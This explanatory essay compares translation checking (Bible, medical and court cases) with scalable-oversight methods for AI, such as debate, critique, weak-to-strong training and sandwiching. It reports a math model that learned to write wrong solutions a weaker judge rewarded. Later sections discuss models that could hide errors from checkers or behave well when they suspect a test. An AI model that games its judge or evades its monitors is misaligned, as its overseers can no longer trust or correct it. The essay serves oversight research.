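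The better of the two ways for people with different knowledge to work together is for both to read the source and the translation, where one knows the languages especially well and the other knows the subject. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), evaluators rated subject experts' corrections of specialised texts higher on average than professional translators'. The translators' results also tended to be worse when the machine draft was worse, while a poor draft seemed to affect the experts less. The study compared the two groups rather than pairing them, but it suggests that an expert could catch errors that a translator would miss. The wrong acronyms in the test by Sarti and colleagues may be an example. It would probably help if both people worked from the uncorrected draft, so that neither was influenced by the other's corrections.

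In a small language, each person may have only part of the necessary knowledge. The Armenian study paired a native speaker with a doctor or nurse practitioner, which makes a single check with two steps, both of which must work to catch an error. If the native speaker accurately explains what a faulty translation says 90% of the time, and the clinician then recognises the danger 90% of the time, they catch 81% of errors. Two checkers who each knew both the language and medicine, and each caught 81% of errors, would together catch 96% if they worked independently. A project without such checkers could get closer to 96% by having two native speakers explain the text separately, though the clinician's mistakes would still affect both results.

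When two people can read both languages, the best pair of checkers is usually a translator and a subject expert. When nobody can, it is more promising to have a native speaker explain the translation and a model compare it with the source than to add a second model. A second model is the cheapest addition but the most likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Who found the errors

In most of the cases below, the person who found the error knew the language and was not part of the original check. In the one exception, a Bible team used a program called AQuA, which found what people had missed. The table gives one example or estimate for each case.

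| Case | Who checked | What they could see | What was missed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apal Bible translation | The translators and their consultant | The draft, or a back-translation of it | An ambiguous term for crucifixion, for twenty years | Younger members of the team |
| Bible translation checked with AQuA | The people responsible for all the usual checks | The full draft | Part of a verse | AQuA, after which a consultant or trainee confirmed it |
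| Meta's translation system | Automatic scoring programs | The translation, with the source, a reference or both | The seriousness of changing "cucumbers" to "tomatoes" | Researchers using the guidelines for human raters |
| Pali scripture | An expert reading the riskiest fifth (a calculation, not a trial) | Only the translations above the cut-off | About 537 of 1,363 major errors | Nobody individually; the total is an estimate from a labelled sample |
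| Discharge instructions in Chinese | Doctors who could not read Chinese | The English and a quality label | A garbled drug name, which a fifth of them would have handed over | Three bilingual doctors |
| Medical leaflets in eight languages | Programs | Back-translations, professional translations and other models' versions | Unknown | Nobody, because no bilingual reader checked the translations |
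| FEMA's aid information | Apparently nobody who read the languages | Text that looked wrong even to FEMA's spokesperson | Folklore in place of instructions | Local speakers, and a linguist who traced the source |
| Indian Supreme Court judgment in Hindi | Possibly a vetter | The English and the Hindi, if someone vetted it | "Leave granted" translated as approval of a holiday | The judge who wrote the judgment |

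## What translation shows about overseeing capable AI

Most of the errors in the previous section were discovered because someone who knew the language eventually read the text. If an AI system becomes better at a task than any expert, its supervisors will have no such person to ask. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would still work then. The main proposals resemble checks that translators already use, so the translation cases give some idea of where the proposals might fail.

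### Four ways to supervise a stronger model

One approach is to split a task into parts that people can judge. Most people don't have time to check a summary of a 900-page report against the whole report, but they can check a summary of one chapter against that chapter, and then check how a model combined the chapter summaries. Bowman and colleagues describe more elaborate versions, in which people judge a model's work with help from an AI assistant and supervise the assistant in the same way.

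A Bible consultant who checks a draft against the Greek word by word also splits up the task, but each part can look right when the whole is wrong. The Apal verse about the builder followed its model text closely and still gave listeners the wrong idea. Splitting the task saves time but doesn't give judges knowledge they lack, so someone who can't read Garo is no better able to judge a Garo translation one sentence at a time.

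A second model can also look for faults in the first model's answer, so that a person only has to check the criticisms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such critics on programming and logic problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In three of five combinations of models, the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

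A judge can check a criticism of a program by working through the input on which it supposedly fails. People who know no Spanish can't check a criticism of a Spanish translation this way. This may be why Llama 3's written assessments, described earlier, led people to abandon so many correct decisions, while back-translations, which gave them some English to compare, did so less often. When Mehandru and colleagues asked doctors what help they wanted, the most popular choices included a yes-or-no verdict and an explanation of where the errors were. The verdict would be quicker to use, but the explanation would at least give doctors something to question.

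In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy did not improve.

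Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Weighted voting among several human judges reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance.

Courts already use something like debate when a litigant files a translation and the other side looks for mistakes in it. This process works less well if the judge cannot read the language. Suppose two models disagree over whether a Khasi word means "accused" or "convicted". Each can quote other sentences that contain the word, but the judge needs translations of those sentences too, and the models may dispute those translations. Knowledge of a word often comes from thousands of examples, none of which settles its meaning on its own. A debate would be more useful if both sides accepted a dictionary or an existing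 translation as evidence.

The fourth proposal is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it learns what the supervisor meant without copying the mistakes. Researchers test this with a small model as the supervisor and measure how much of the gap between the two models they recover:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

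Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. Training on the weak model's labels has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods to this problem and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But one of the agents' top methods produced no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

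Meta did something similar when it trained BLASER 3 partly on MetricX scores. BLASER 3 then beat the reference-free version of MetricX, but the human ratings in its training data may explain the improvement. In a language without raters, a developer could not calculate the gap recovered, because the formula requires correct labels. A supervisor's consistent mistakes are a particular problem. If it always accepts the wrong word for "rash", the strong model will probably learn that the word is right.

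### Testing oversight while experts still know more

Researchers can test these proposals only on tasks where someone knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants do the task using the model and an oversight method, without help from the experts, who judge the results at the end. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time on new tasks, so supervisors could rely on it where no experts are available.

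As an example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a medical book.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2022, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. They scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results cover only four people on each task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model without its help.

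Later results were less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who sent the assistant more than one message about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. They suggest that some people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working when people no longer know anything the model doesn't.

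In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5, an old model that had the right answer to exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' final answers were 71% correct, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Where the model was wrong, they answered correctly in only 72 of 192 cases, compared with about 96 expected from guessing.

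Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

The doctors' experiment comes close to sandwiching, although Mehandru and colleagues designed it to study when doctors rely on machine translation. Google Translate was better at Chinese than the 65 doctors and worse than the three bilingual doctors who had the answers. The 65 had to decide which translations to use with one of two oversight methods and no expert help. Quality labels improved their decisions more overall but were much worse than back-translation at stopping dangerous errors. A hospital that chose between the methods by average score alone would have picked the wrong one, so sandwiching tests should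 count severe errors separately.

The experiment differs from full sandwiching because the doctors could only accept or reject each translation, not question the system or reword the English and try again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual measure of success as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with the model. To measure this gap in translation, researchers could let doctors revise the English until they were satisfied, then have bilingual doctors compare the results with translations they had supervised themselves. The study of Czech and Estonian web forms gives a reason for caution, because back-translation made the writers more confident without clearly improving their translations.

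### Who judges the strongest model

Stronger judges did better in the Pali study, which helps a project with a large text and a small budget. It can translate with cheaper models and use stronger ones to choose the passages an expert should read. But *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* acknowledges that a project already translating with the strongest model has no clearly stronger judge.

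AI developers face this problem whenever they train a new model that is better than all existing ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model from the previous generation is a natural choice of judge. Such a judge is weaker than the model it supervises, unlike the judge in the Pali study.

Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge deciding which solutions earned a reward. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher (74.7%,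 up from 72.6%). Training with an answer key gave 77.3%.

A weaker judge can therefore be useful, but the result depended on keeping the critic's arguments short. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers eventually set a limit of 150 words, which may be too few to explain a difficult error.

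It is unclear whether the method would work for translation. Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself, so it had some basis for judging an objection. A weaker model that can barely read Garo would have to rely on the critic to explain what a sentence means.

A project could instead give the judge information the translator did not have, such as a specialist dictionary or a published translation of a similar passage. It could also use an equally strong model from another developer, though strong models tend to make the same mistakes. For high-stakes translation, the best judge of the strongest model is probably still a person who knows the languages and the subject, using AI tools to compare long texts. This works only while such people know things the model does not, the same condition Recchia and colleagues identified in the 2022 results.

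### Why translation would make a good test

A doctor who cannot read Armenian has a real knowledge gap when relying on an AI translation into that language. Many oversight experiments have to create such a gap, for example by hiding a story from the judge or allowing only five minutes to read it. The translation errors are also real, so researchers do not have to guess what mistakes a model might make. Because patients and litigants act on the translations, hospitals and courts have a reason to pay for a checking method that works.

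Native speakers can also settle many of the disputes later. Researchers can withhold the speakers' judgements until the end of an experiment, as sandwiching requires, and then use them to find which errors the method missed. An answer key serves the same purpose in mathematics, but few people will ever need to supervise AI on competition problems.

Translation also lets researchers vary the language while keeping the text and the participants the same, an advantage other tasks seldom offer. They could test one oversight method on the same leaflet in Spanish, Vietnamese and Somali to see how quickly the method becomes less reliable as the model's knowledge of the language weakens.

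Few researchers seem to have used translation in this way. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes a related experiment to test whether a model trained to answer honestly when people can check will stay honest when they can't. The supervisors would know only English, and the model would answer questions about French. They could train it on questions about grammar and literal meaning, then ask it whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. French speakers would know the correct answers. French is convenient, but a model has seen so much of it that the results might not apply to a language with few speakers.

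No published study appears to have run a full sandwiching test on translation into a low-resource language. Recchia and colleagues used Lojban questions that come fairly close, but these covered only whether sentences were grammatical.

Researchers could start cheaply by testing an oversight method on the discharge instructions that translators graded in Seattle, if the hospital can share them. English-speaking doctors would use the method to decide which machine-translated sections to hand out, and the existing grades would show how often they were right. The Chinese and Vietnamese sections would be a fairer test than the Somali ones. About half of them had a harmful error, whereas nearly all the Somali sections did, so a doctor who rejected every Somali section would look very accurate. However, neither Chinese nor Vietnamese has the shortage of speakers that makes translations into small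 languages so hard to check.

### Objections to the comparison

A translation system is not normally trying to deceive its checker. When Google Translate wrongly used the word for soybeans, it was not trying to get an error past a doctor. A capable AI system that was trying to hide something could put its errors where nobody would look, so a check that catches accidental mistakes might fail completely.

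But a system that isn't deceptive at first can learn to mislead its checker. Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model that learned to exploit its judge because wrong solutions that looked right earned rewards. Training a translation model on automatic scores carries the same risk. Researchers can also add deception on purpose by telling a model to change a dose in a way that back-translation will not reveal. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate already gives a model an incentive to argue for wrong answers, which makes a sandwiching test harder and more realistic.

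These experiments would still not cover a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, or guarantee that a model reports everything it knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses the difficulty of making a system honest about things the person asking cannot observe. For example, a translation model might have learned that a phrase is ambiguous but still give one confident version because the people who rated its answers preferred that.

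Another objection is that an expert's answer is not always the only right one, because some disagreements about a translation are differences of interpretation, as with Buddhist doctrinal terms. The Pali labels suggest that this matters much more for minor errors than for major ones. Of the 500 translations that Metzger also labelled, the AI panel labelled 170 as minor errors, and Metzger considered 96 of those perfectly valid. The panel labelled 117 as major errors, and Metzger considered only six of those valid.

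A test could count only major errors, such as a lost negation or a wrong dose. Researchers could also remove any item on which native speakers disagree, but that would make the test easier than real supervision. People will disagree about how to judge much of the work they want from capable AI, such as whether a business plan is prudent, so it would be useful to keep some disputed passages and report the results on them separately.

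The last objection is harder to answer because nobody can train a person to know more than any human expert, whereas a hospital can train more Somali translators and a Bible agency can train more consultants, even if it takes many years. Sandwiching imitates the lack of qualified judges by keeping the experts out until the end, but it can only test models that are weaker than the experts, so a method that works in these tests may fail on stronger models. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which every oversight method tested became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. Tests across many languages could show how fast this happens, but researchers would still have to guess whether the trend continues.

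Translating animal communication comes closer to the situation that worries AI safety researchers. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* considers how a system might translate the language of highly intelligent animals, such as whales, into English without paired examples. Nobody speaks both languages or could be trained to. People could check whether a translation helps to predict what the whales do next, but that would be weak evidence about the meaning of any one sentence. Whale communication could not replace Somali or Chinese in a sandwiching test, because nobody could supply the answers at the end.
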